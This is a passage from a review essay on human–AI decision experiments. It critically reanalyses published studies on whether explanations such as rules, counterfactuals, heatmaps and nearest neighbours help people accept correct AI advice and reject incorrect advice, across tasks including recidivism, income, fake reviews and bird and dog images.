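On the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people were significantly more accurate with its prediction than without, whether or not they saw the rule. Seeing the rule made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69% of the time, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

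Without the advice-only group, the income result would have suggested that explanations helped, because people given predictions and rules did clearly better than people with no AI. Alufaisan and colleagues make this point, calling the inference "reasonable but flawed".

The study had enough participants for a better than 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small benefit from the rules. Still, participants seem to have paid little attention to the rules. Adding a rule did not measurably slow them down, although they took 1.6 seconds longer to answer about income than about reoffending, probably because the census profiles had more inputs to read. When participants who saw the AI's predictions described their strategies, 80 mentioned only the data, 39 mentioned both the data and the AI, and 16 said they mainly followed the AI.

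### When the model is wrong

A display could help people catch errors without changing their overall accuracy if it also led them to reject some correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases where the model's score was a false positive or a false negative. In these cases, people who saw diverse counterfactuals made significantly better predictions than people who saw the score without an explanation (p < 0.05). The other three displays made no significant difference.

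This seems to clash with the overall result, in which diverse counterfactuals had a gain of 0.45 and the score without an explanation had 0.56. If both results are real, people who saw diverse counterfactuals must have done worse when the model was right. Their prediction score was about 0.01 lower overall. If the model was wrong in a third of cases and the counterfactuals raised people's scores by 0.03 in those cases, they would have had to lower them by the same amount in the rest.

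Caution alone could produce this pattern. Suppose the model rates a defendant at 8 and the counterfactuals lead people to answer 6 instead of 8. The prediction score rises from 0.36 to 0.64 if the defendant doesn't reoffend, and falls from 0.96 to 0.84 if the defendant does. People who moved every answer towards the middle would do better on the model's errors without recognising any of them. Their overall score would fall if the model was wrong about fewer than 30% of the defendants it rated at 8.

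Ibrahim and colleagues report how each display affected people only for cases where the model was wrong. Without the same breakdown for cases where it was right, it is unclear whether a display helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice or made them more cautious about all advice.

Participants' comments suggest how diverse counterfactuals could have helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. One person thought the algorithm was "off base" because it would have given a lower risk to a defendant with more juvenile misdemeanours. This is the kind of intuition about mechanism that Chen, Feng and colleagues described. Selective counterfactuals could not have exposed this flaw because they never changed juvenile misdemeanours. It is unknown whether such oddities were more common when the model was wrong.

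Another participant lowered the rating when a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have predicted a lower risk. This is a sensible use of a counterfactual, which can show how near a case is to the model's boundary. But the software, DiCE, generated counterfactuals at random within limits and did not always choose small changes. Some participants started ignoring the counterfactuals because they contained extreme age differences or very high numbers of convictions. A method that searched for the closest counterfactual might have worked better.

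Race is another possible explanation for the result. The model did not use race, but participants saw it in the profile, and on average they lowered the model's scores more for black defendants than for white defendants. The difference was 0.59 points with diverse counterfactuals and 0.15 points with the unexplained score. One participant reported lowering black defendants' scores because they assumed the algorithm would reflect racism in society. Lowering a score improves the prediction when the model overestimates the risk, so some of the apparent benefit of diverse counterfactuals could come from this adjustment.

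The result could also be due to chance. If none of the four displays affected how people handled errors, four independent comparisons would still produce at least one result with p < 0.05 about 19% of the time. The true chance is somewhat lower because all four displays share a comparison group. A standard correction for four tests would require p < 0.0125, and the paper gives only p < 0.05.

The paper reports more than fifty significance tests and mentions no correction for their number. Twenty-five of them cover five kinds of good judgement in each of the five groups that saw the model's score. Seven of these 25 were positive. In every group, including the one without explanations, participants who happened to get a more accurate set of scores gave the model more weight, which accounts for five of the seven positive results.

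The other two positive results are isolated. With diverse counterfactuals, people's opinions of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced. The same was true of fairness with complete attribution. Among the twenty tests that were not part of the consistent result, chance alone would produce about one with p < 0.05.

In the analysis of errors, one display made people better at handling errors than they were with the unexplained score, and three made no significant difference. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that certain explanations could "legitimize or disguise" inaccurate and unfair predictions. This doesn't follow, because an explanation that disguises errors should make people worse at handling them than they are with the unexplained score. The results support only the weaker criticism that three of the displays may have been useless for handling errors.

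Alufaisan and colleagues tested more directly whether people distinguish correct from incorrect predictions, because participants gave yes/no answers and the researchers compared how often they followed each kind. People followed correct predictions more often, particularly on income. Rules did not significantly change how often people followed the AI overall (p = 0.62) or the difference between correct and incorrect predictions.

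Because the design had one stage, some of that difference may reflect people reaching the right answer on their own. Comparing people who saw the rules with those who didn't is still fair, because they were assigned at random.

When predicting reoffending, 10 of the 50 people who saw plain predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw rules. When predicting income, nobody who saw plain predictions was more accurate than the AI, compared with one person who also saw rules. These counts are too small to show that rules did harm, but they don't suggest that rules help people outperform the AI.

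### Several formats in one interface

People may need more than one kind of explanation. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave people access to five explanation tools while they judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. The tools were SHAP scores, a counterfactual showing the smallest change that would flip the prediction, a path through a decision tree, a plot of how one input affects predictions in general, and a what-if tool for editing an applicant's details and getting a new prediction.

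The 306 participants each judged ten applicants in a two-stage design. A control group saw only the AI's prediction. A second group could open the five tools from a dashboard, and a third reached them through a chat with fixed menus. A fourth group used a similar chat that encouraged them to compare the explanations with the three inputs they had considered most important. A fifth group could type questions freely to an assistant based on OpenAI's large language model GPT-4.

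| Interface | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Final answers matching the AI | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 74% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 86% | 34 |
| Menu chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 89% | 52 |
| Chat about the person's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 85% | 45 |
| Language model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 89% | 62 |

With all four interfaces, people switched to the AI's answer more often when they were wrong and the AI was right, which raised RAIR. They also gave up more of their own correct answers, which lowered RSR. The fall in RSR is statistically clear for every interface, but the evidence for the rise in RAIR is weaker. Only the menu chat differed significantly from the control group on RAIR, and the overall test (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues used. Final accuracy did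 not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059).

The individual values of RAIR and RSR need careful interpretation. The AI was 70% accurate, making three errors in ten loans, so each person's RSR is based on at most three decisions. In the control group, people switched to the AI's answer in 31% of disagreements. Yet the table implies that they switched in 35% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 43% of those where it was wrong. The overall rate can't be lower than both of these rates if all three come from the same cases. The figures must therefore depend on how the researchers averaged over participants, and perhaps on how they treated people who had no relevant cases.

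The other columns avoid this problem because they cover all ten loans for everyone. In a yes/no task where the AI is right 70% of the time,

accuracy = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × (1 − F)

agreement with the AI = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × F

where H and F are, as before, the shares of correct and incorrect advice that people accept. Solving the two equations for each group gives the following rates, which could be off by up to two percentage points because the published figures are rounded.

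| Interface | Correct advice accepted (H) | Incorrect advice accepted (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Menu chat | 90% | 87% |
| Chat about the person's own reasons | 85% | 85% |
| Language model chat | 87% | 93% |

Here acceptance includes cases where the person had already chosen the same answer as the AI. Even with plain predictions, people barely distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. The dashboard and the two menu-based chats raised acceptance of correct and incorrect advice by similar amounts. People who used the menu chat had the highest accuracy, but their d′ was about 0.17, the same as in the control group. They were more accurate because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right, as with Display A in the earlier invented example. People who used the language model chat accepted incorrect advice slightly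 more often than correct advice.

Every group was also less accurate than the AI alone, so people who accepted all of its advice would have scored above every group's average.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. In an exploratory analysis, people who felt they understood the AI better also tended to overrely on it more. But the results for the language model chat fit this account poorly. People using the other three interfaces rated the AI as significantly more understandable and predictable than the control group did. Users of the language model chat did not, yet they overrelied on the AI the most. They were also the worst of the explanation groups at naming the inputs that SHAP ranked highest. Fluent answers may have persuaded them without making them feel they understood the AI, though the experiment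 did not test this.

People with access to explanations spent much longer on the study, and those with the language model chat took almost three times as long as the control group. The extra time did not improve their judgement. Unlike the highlighted routes in the maze experiments, none of these tools lets people check the answer itself.

The interfaces combined five tools and users chose which to open, so we cannot tell from the experiment which format increased overreliance. People who used the menu-based chats had to view at least two types of explanation, but one person could view SHAP scores and a counterfactual while another viewed two others.

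### How well prior knowledge explains the results

Familiarity with a task is evidently not enough to make attribution helpful. Ibrahim and colleagues used the same subject as Wang and Yin's familiar task, and their participants did no better with SHAP than with the plain score. For their experiment, He and colleagues chose loans partly because most people are familiar with them, but access to SHAP and other tools made participants accept more incorrect advice. Alufaisan and colleagues tested rules on two subjects that most people have opinions about, and the rules did not help either.

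None of these experiments repeats Wang and Yin's closely enough to refute it. Rules are a different kind of explanation from attributions, and He and colleagues tested several tools together. Ibrahim and colleagues used a one-stage design and asked for a risk rating instead of a yes/no answer. Their attributions only ranked the inputs by importance, which gives less information than numerical scores.

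Attribution may have helped Wang and Yin's participants by showing them which recidivism predictions were uncertain. If the scores for and against a prediction almost cancel out, the prediction is close to the model's threshold, and people can see that it is uncertain without knowing much about crime or judging whether the reasons are good. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their advised groups a score from 0 to 10, which already contains that information, so attribution had less to add. But this can't fully explain the results, because attribution would reveal the same uncertainty on forest cover, where it helped less.

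An experiment on income illustrates why knowledge of the subject may not help. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether attributions for individual predictions help people decide when to trust a model. They describe a low-confidence prediction whose explanation gave a sensible reason that would often appear beside confident predictions too. Someone who knows a lot about incomes would find nothing wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations meant to help people calibrate their trust in individual predictions should change with the model's uncertainty. *Guided By AI* reports that showing people the model's confidence in each prediction did help them calibrate their trust.

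These results fit the theory of Chen, Feng and colleagues better than they fit a simple rule that explanations work better on familiar tasks. The theory would predict the disappointing results on forest cover. Knowledge helps only if the reasons people recognise as bad are more common when the model is wrong, and two familiar tasks can easily differ in this. Prior knowledge therefore explains the failures in Wang and Yin's experiments better than it explains the success.

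A stronger test would vary people's knowledge while keeping the task the same. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized one such comparison, in which seven therapists and ten laypeople used counterfactuals and feature importance to help them assess how well stroke survivors moved. Seventeen people are too few for firm conclusions about expertise, and therapists differ from laypeople in more than their knowledge of the task.

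Researchers could run a larger version of Wang and Yin's forest task in which they teach a random half of the participants which trees grow at which elevations and on which soils. Within each half, some people would see only the predictions and others would also see attributions. If the benefit of attributions depends on prior knowledge, attributions should make people who had the lesson better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones and do little for the rest.

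## Experiments on fake reviews and other text

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) tested whether AI advice and explanations could help people spot fake hotel reviews. They used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by online workers who imagined a stay. A linear model, which adds up a learned weight for each word, correctly classified 87% of the reviews kept aside for testing. People without help correctly classified 51.1%, barely better than chance.

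### Which groups saw the AI's answer

Lai and Tan compared nine groups of 80 people. After three practice reviews, each person judged 20 more in a one-stage design.

| What people saw with the review | AI's answer shown? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | No | 51.1% |
| Two similar reviews | No | Not significantly above 51.1% |
| Ten influential words in one colour | No | Slightly above 51.1% |
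| Heatmap of ten influential words | No | Slightly above 51.1% |
| AI's answer | Yes | 61.9% |
| AI's answer and two similar reviews | Yes | 69.7% |
| AI's answer and a random heatmap | Yes | About 69% |
| AI's answer and a heatmap | Yes | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | Yes | 74.6% |

The heatmap shaded words with larger weights a darker blue, but did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". The two similar reviews came from the training data. One was always labelled genuine and the other fake, so people had to judge which one their review resembled more. People who saw only the similar reviews took 14.4 minutes on average, compared with 8.3 minutes for people who saw the AI's answer and its stated accuracy.

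Without the AI's answer, explanations helped participants only a little. Lai and Tan suspect that even the small gain from highlighting came from the practice reviews. One participant had noticed that the practice review with the most "My's" and "I's" was fake, and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

People who saw the AI's answer and the heatmap were 21 points more accurate than people without help, but people who saw only the answer had about half that gain. A single sentence about the AI's accuracy helped at least as much as any of the explanations.

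### What the random heatmap controls for

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed this experiment with their decision-theoretic framework and estimated how much each explanation added to the AI's answer alone:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The random heatmap highlighted as many words as the real one but picked them by chance. It looks like an explanation and might make people read more closely or think the AI more capable, but it contains no information about how the model reached its answer. Any gain from the real heatmap that depended on the model's weights should have disappeared when the words were random, but most of the gain remained.

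The overlap between the intervals doesn't prove that the two heatmaps are equally good, partly because both gains use the same comparison group. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the real heatmap ahead by 3 points, give or take about 3, so the model's weights may have added anywhere from nothing to 6 points. The experiment had no equivalent control for the similar reviews, such as a group that saw two reviews picked at random, so it can't show whether similarity mattered.

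People followed the AI's answer in 78.7% of cases with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one, a significant difference (p < 0.001). The real heatmap therefore made people accept more advice. Lai and Tan take this as a sign that people can get valuable information from the weights, but the real heatmap may just have looked more convincing than one that highlights "the" and "was".

Separating correct from incorrect predictions gives better evidence. All five groups that saw the AI's answer accepted correct predictions more often than incorrect ones. The difference was significant for the group told the AI's accuracy (p < 0.001) and the group shown a random heatmap (p = 0.015), but not for the groups shown the real heatmap, similar reviews or the answer alone.

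The published accuracy and acceptance figures imply that people with the real heatmap accepted about 79% of correct predictions and 74% of incorrect ones, a d′ of 0.18. With the random heatmap, the rates were roughly 74% and 67%. People barely distinguished correct from incorrect predictions with either heatmap. Each person saw only two or three incorrect predictions, too few to show that the random heatmap was better.

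Higher acceptance can explain nearly all of the real heatmap's benefit. If people accept a share t of the AI's answers without regard to whether they are correct,

accuracy = 0.87 × t + 0.13 × (1 − t)

For t = 78.7%, this gives 71.2%. People actually scored 72.5%, so discrimination contributed 1.3 points. Better discrimination therefore accounts for at most 1.3 of the 10.6 points that the heatmap added, assuming that people who saw only the AI's answer did no worse than accepting at random. Their results give no reason to doubt that assumption.

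Another part of the study suggests that almost any extra detail can raise acceptance of the AI's advice. Lai and Tan told some people that the AI was only 50% accurate, without changing its predictions. They followed it more often, and were more accurate, than people told nothing about its accuracy. The effect largely disappeared when the statement added that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

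### Why explanations added nothing to sentiment judgements

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its advice, so those people would have done better by accepting all of it. To give people and the AI a fair chance of doing better together than either could alone, the researchers chose tasks on which the two were about equally accurate.

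In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. In pilot studies, unaided people judged 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews correctly, and the researchers selected 50 of each so that the AI judged about 84% correctly. The third task used 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People scored 67% on this task in a pilot, and the AI scored 65%.

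The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanation groups saw these too, along with one of several displays:

- Highlights on the words that supported the AI's answer.
- Highlights on the words that supported each of the two possible answers.
- An adaptive display that showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%.

The highlighted words came from LIME for most groups, but one group on each review task saw an adaptive display with phrases that a researcher had picked. For the LSAT questions, the researchers used short written arguments instead of highlights, including arguments for the AI's wrong answers.

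With about 100 people in each group, no explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the AI's answer (p = 0.24). Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimated that the gains from explanations were between −0.02 and 0.00 on beer reviews and between 0.00 and 0.01 on book reviews. The clearest effect was a slight loss on beer reviews from highlighting both sides, with an interval from −0.03 to −0.01.

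Guo, Ustun and Hullman attribute the contrast with fake reviews to how well people could do without explanations. Someone who reads that a beer tastes stale already knows the review is negative, so highlighting "stale" adds nothing. But people's decisions about hotel reviews contained little information about which were fake, even when they had the AI's answer, so an explanation could add much more.

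This account has trouble with the random heatmap, which improved accuracy without containing any useful information about the model. Another possibility is that explanations lead people to hand over more decisions to the AI. If they hand over an extra share q, without picking the cases in which the AI is right, then

change in accuracy = q × (AI's accuracy − people's accuracy without the explanation)

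If q is 40%, accuracy should move 40% of the way from people's score to the AI's. On hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's answer scored 61.9% and the AI scored 87%, so accuracy should rise by about 10 points. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89% and the AI scored 84%, so accuracy should fall by 2 points. Both predictions are close to the re-estimated effects. However, the 40% comes from fitting the hotel result, so only the beer result tests the idea, and a range of other values would fit the beer result about as well.

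The LSAT results help separate the two accounts. People had plenty of room to improve on these questions, unlike on the reviews, yet the written arguments still didn't help. This is what one would expect if explanations mainly increase acceptance, because people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were already more accurate than the AI. The evidence is limited because written arguments may affect people differently from the highlights used for the reviews.

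Bansal and colleagues also found that, on beer and LSAT, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On books, when the AI was wrong, people did about 5% better with this display than with confidence alone.

The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easier to spot, because most people who judged those reviews without the AI got them right. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, so they could notice these mistakes and start trusting themselves more. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people judging books said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT.

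Few participants described using explanations to catch errors. In the comments the researchers coded, 138 people mentioned using the explanations. Twenty-nine said they used them to read faster, and 17 to check the AI's reasoning.

The two studies also used different baselines. Bansal and colleagues gave their comparison group the AI's confidence, whereas Lai and Tan's advice-only group saw neither confidence nor overall accuracy. On hotel reviews, the heatmap group was 10.6 points ahead of the advice-only group but 2 points behind the group that was told the AI's accuracy.

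### Teaching people before they judge

A tutorial might help if people can't use explanations because they know too little about fake reviews. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested tutorials using the same hotel reviews in three experiments with 480 people each.

In the first experiment, people took a tutorial and then judged 20 reviews without help from the AI. One tutorial was a list of guidelines from research papers. For example, fake reviews tend to mention husbands and business trips, while genuine ones say more about the layout of the room. Three other tutorials each consisted of ten training reviews, which people judged before seeing the true label, the AI's answer and the highlighted words. The researchers chose the reviews at random for one of these tutorials, with an algorithm that covered as many important words as possible for another, and with an algorithm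 that repeated important words at intervals for the third. A fifth tutorial combined the guidelines with this third set of reviews.

People scored about 60% after the tutorials, compared with 54.6% without one, according to Bansal and colleagues. Only the guidelines (p = 0.018) and the random examples (p = 0.007) were significantly better than no tutorial, and the tutorials did not differ significantly from one another. Carefully chosen examples had no visible benefit over random ones.

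People's opinions of the tutorials were a poor guide to how accurate they became. Ninety percent of those who took the combined tutorial called it useful, a significantly higher share than for random examples, but they were no more accurate than people who saw random examples.

Interviews with 16 graduate students suggest why people learned so little from the examples. Seven of the 12 who saw examples memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were confused about why the highlighted words counted as signs of a fake or genuine review.

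In the second experiment, all participants took the combined tutorial, but the help they had while judging reviews varied. Highlighting influential words in a single colour made no significant difference (p = 0.67). Marking words that suggested a fake review in red and words that suggested a genuine one in green raised accuracy from about 60% to above 70%. Adding the AI's answer, the guidelines and a statement of the AI's accuracy did not significantly improve on this.

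The coloured words reveal much of the AI's answer, although Lai and colleagues see them as a way to improve decisions while leaving people more control. When most of the strongest words are red, the model has usually classified the review as fake, so people who count colours are following the AI whether or not the screen states its answer. The experiment also had no group that saw the answer without highlights, so it can't show what the highlights add to advice.

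The groups that saw the AI's answer trusted correct predictions significantly more than incorrect ones. This is more encouraging than the result for Lai and Tan's heatmap, but everyone in these groups had taken the tutorial and seen coloured words, so either could have caused it. The one-stage design may also explain some of the difference. The tutorial gave them no practice in recognising the AI's errors, because the model had classified all ten tutorial examples correctly.

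Lai and colleagues see some hope for complementary performance because 26 of 320 people with coloured words beat the model on their own set of 20 reviews, compared with only 2 of 480 people in the first experiment. With so few reviews per person, luck is enough to explain the 26 wins. If a person is right 72% of the time, the model is right 86% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the person would beat the model on about one set in ten.

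The third experiment compared people with and without a tutorial. Participants saw highlights from different models but were not told the AI's answer. Highlights from the linear model helped more than those from BERT, a neural network for language, even though BERT was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%). The tutorial improved people's accuracy with every kind of highlight. Because every group saw highlights, the experiment can't show whether the tutorial made them more useful or helped people on its own.

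### Seven formats and an agent that was sometimes wrong

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) compared more explanation formats than any of the experiments above. Their 286 participants answered common-sense questions after seeing suggestions from a virtual agent. One question described a pet that eats at 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. and sees a vet every six months, and asked whether it was a dog, a cat, a hamster or a fish. The agent was wrong on five of the 14 main questions.

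Each person saw the agent's advice either alone or with one of seven kinds of explanation. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and when the agent was wrong, the explanation supported its wrong answer. The counterfactual explanation gave the second most likely answer and the changes needed to make it the first choice. The case-based explanation showed three earlier scenarios with their answers. The decision tree, which resembles a rule, led to the suggestion through three true-or-false checks.

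Silva and colleagues measured inappropriate compliance, meaning how often people accepted the agent's wrong suggestions. It did not differ significantly between formats, and neither did acceptance of correct suggestions or overall accuracy. The paper does not report a compliance rate for each format.

It does give people's ratings of how much they agreed with the wrong suggestions. The table shows these alongside their ratings of how understandable and useful the explanations were. A positive agreement score means people agreed on average.

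| Format | Explainability rating (30 to 210) | Agreement with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | Negative |
| Case-based | 172 | Positive |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | −13.5 |
| Feature importance scores | 167 | −13.7 |
| Share of experts choosing the answer | 166 | Positive |
| Decision tree | 164 | +10.8 |
| No explanation | 158 | Negative |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | Negative |

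People agreed with wrong suggestions significantly more when they saw a decision tree than when they saw feature scores (p = 0.018) or a sentence about the most relevant feature (p = 0.020). These p-values are probably too small, because the analysis treated about 1,400 ratings as independent even though each person supplied around five. The difference in agreement didn't lead to a significant difference in behaviour. Silva and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted some suggestions they disagreed with because the agent never expressed doubt.

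Counterfactuals were the only format that people rated significantly more explainable than no explanation. A decision-maker might reasonably prefer them for that reason, but the experiment gives no evidence that they help people reject bad advice.

The study could also have missed a sizeable benefit. Each format had about 36 participants, who each saw only five wrong suggestions. If people accept about half of the wrong suggestions, a comparison of two formats would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference were at least 15 percentage points. The results therefore neither support nor rule out Silva and colleagues' warning that several kinds of explanation may increase reliance on wrong advice.

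## Experiments on identifying birds, mushrooms and other images

Example-based explanations should work better for pictures than for loan files or hotel reviews, because people can compare photographs at a glance. If an AI labels a bird a lorikeet and shows three lorikeets beside it, a person can look for differences, which is closer to checking the answer than reading a list of scores is.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

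Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 online participants to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Of these, 161 saw pictures from ImageNet, a collection that covers 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and 159 saw only dogs, from 120 breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's label and its confidence. A comparison group saw nothing more, and each of the other groups also saw one of four displays:

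- A heat map from Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that contributed most to the network's score for its label.
- A heat map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence highest.
- A heat map of the most prominent object, which a separate program drew without using the classifier at all.
- The three most similar training photographs from the category that the classifier had named.

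Each person judged 30 photographs in a one-stage design. Before each judgement, everyone read a definition of the named category and saw three photographs that the classifier had confidently and correctly placed in it. The comparison group therefore also saw examples, so the experiment tests what similar examples add to typical ones.

The classifier was right about a third of the photographs and wrong about another third. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered in ways people would hardly notice so that the classifier got them wrong. The accuracy columns in the table cover all three kinds, but the acceptance columns leave out the adversarial images.

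| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Correct labels accepted | Incorrect labels accepted | Dogs accuracy | Correct labels accepted | Incorrect labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 86% | 39% | 61.7% | 75% | 58% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 89% | 41% | 60.6% | 78% | 61% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 87% | 40% | 56.7% | 79% | 68% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 84% | 40% | 61.7% | 71% | 54% |
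| Three neighbours | 76.1% | 89% | 37% | 57.2% | 80% | 67% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours were the most accurate, and significantly more accurate than people shown Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map (p < 0.035). Nguyen and colleagues do not list the neighbours group's 3.6-point lead over the comparison group as significant. But on dogs, people shown neighbours or extremal perturbation were significantly less accurate than the comparison group (p < 0.024).

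On ImageNet, d′ calculated from the acceptance rates was 1.34 for the comparison group and 1.58 for people shown neighbours. On dogs, it was 0.47 without an explanation and 0.39 with neighbours. Each rate is based on only 300 to 350 judgements, so the differences of three or four points on ImageNet could be due to chance. The rise in accepted errors on dogs, from 58% to 67%, is less likely to be.

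Nguyen and colleagues attribute the reversal to how different the categories look. In one case, the classifier labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet. The neighbours were real lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters don't have, so the mistake was easy to see. But when the classifier confuses two dog breeds, the closest members of the wrong breed can look almost identical to the dog in the picture.

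The contrast is clearest for errors that the classifier made with low confidence. On ImageNet, the comparison group accepted 21% of these wrong labels, while people shown neighbours accepted 11%. On dogs, the comparison group accepted 33% and people shown neighbours accepted 44%. People shown neighbours also caught fewer errors on the adversarial dog images, where the published averages imply that they caught about 58%, compared with 68% for people without an explanation.

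The researchers also estimated how accurate people would be on unaltered photographs mixed in the same proportions as in the full collections. On dogs, the estimate was highest for people shown neighbours, at 82.9%. A simple rule that accepts the label whenever the classifier is at least 50% confident reached 81.1%, which was better than every other group.

This is consistent with the earlier result, because neighbours made people more willing to accept dog labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right. The classifier labels about 71% of these dog photographs correctly and with high confidence. People shown neighbours accepted 97% of those labels, while the comparison group accepted 87%. This difference added more than seven percentage points to their overall accuracy.

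On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the same kind of rule with a threshold of 55% scored 80.8%, people with only the label and confidence scored 84.8%, and people with the best heat map scored 88.8%. People therefore achieved half of the improvement over the AI without any explanation.

It is doubtful that the heat maps helped by showing how the classifier worked. In the main comparison, the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly on ImageNet, although one of them was unrelated to the classifier. Lai and Tan's random heat map of hotel reviews raised the same doubt.

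A smaller test used 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw neighbours judged 76.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and the five who saw Grad-CAM judged 68.0% correctly. The difference is in the same direction as in the main study, but the groups were very small and no participant saw only the label and confidence.

### Mushrooms

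In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) studied people picking wild mushrooms with advice from an AI, a task in which a wrong decision could be fatal. They divided 501 participants between three kinds of explanation: Grad-CAM, nearest neighbours, and concepts from network dissection, a method that names the colours, textures or objects that parts of a network respond to. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most.

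According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, Grad-CAM had no significant effect, and neighbours helped people only when the advice was incorrect. If people shown neighbours noticed more errors and still accepted correct advice as often, they became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. However, the lack of a significant effect on correct advice is weaker evidence than a measured absence of harm.

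The effects also varied by mushroom. Humer and colleagues found that explanations seemed to work best when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. An average over all the mushrooms therefore depends on which ones the researchers chose, and a set with many look-alikes could make the same format look worse.

### Birds in a two-stage design

Nguyen and colleagues had people answer only once, so the accuracy figures and acceptance rates don't show who changed their mind. Casolin and colleagues had 274 people name the species of 12 birds before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. About half were psychology students, and most of the others came from an online crowdworking site. Since few would know much about birds, everyone could consult a reference picture of each species.

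The AI was right about seven of the 12 birds (58%), which matched people's accuracy in pilot studies. The researchers told participants that the AI was about as accurate as an average person. One group saw only the AI's suggestion. The other groups also saw either a SHAP heat map, the two nearest neighbours, or those neighbours with SHAP heat maps drawn on them.

| Display | First accuracy | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
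|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| SHAP | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| SHAP and examples | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Compared with plain advice, examples raised RAIR by 7.9 points and lowered RSR by 9.5. People who saw examples corrected more of their own mistakes when the AI was right, but also gave up more of their own right answers when it was wrong. When people saw both formats, RAIR rose by 9.3 points and RSR fell by 16.1. Examples increased reliance on the AI at least as much when it was wrong as when it was right.

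A rough d′ from these averages is 0.99 for advice only, 0.79 for examples, 0.61 for the combined display and 0.54 for SHAP. The estimates are rough partly because a person and the AI can both be wrong when there are several species to choose from. They provide no evidence that an explanation helped people decide when to switch.

The evidence is stronger for the fall in RSR than for the rise in RAIR. Overall tests found differences between the four groups on both measures (p = 0.007 for RAIR and p = 0.008 for RSR). The researchers then chose which groups to compare after seeing the data, and used Scheffé's method, which widens the margins of error to allow for such choices. The two groups shown examples, taken together, had a lower RSR than the group given plain advice, by between 1.0 and 24.6 points. Their RAIR was higher than that of the SHAP group, by between 0.3 and 32.9 points, but this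 comparison does not show whether it was higher than with plain advice.

If the four groups were about the same size, the difference between examples alone and advice alone is 7.9 points in RAIR, give or take about 11, and 9.5 points in RSR, give or take about 9. We can therefore be fairly confident that examples made people less likely to keep their own correct answers. It is less certain that examples made people accept more correct advice.

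On average, all four groups were more accurate with the AI's help than they had been alone, and more accurate than the AI, so complementary performance here did not depend on giving people explanations. Final accuracy barely differed between the groups because the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so extra switching corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

Casolin and colleagues separated people whose first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's from those who did worse. Only the first group showed the differences between examples and SHAP. This finding is tentative because its intervals are at the 90% level. If it holds, examples swayed the people who started with the most correct answers and so had the most to lose by changing them.

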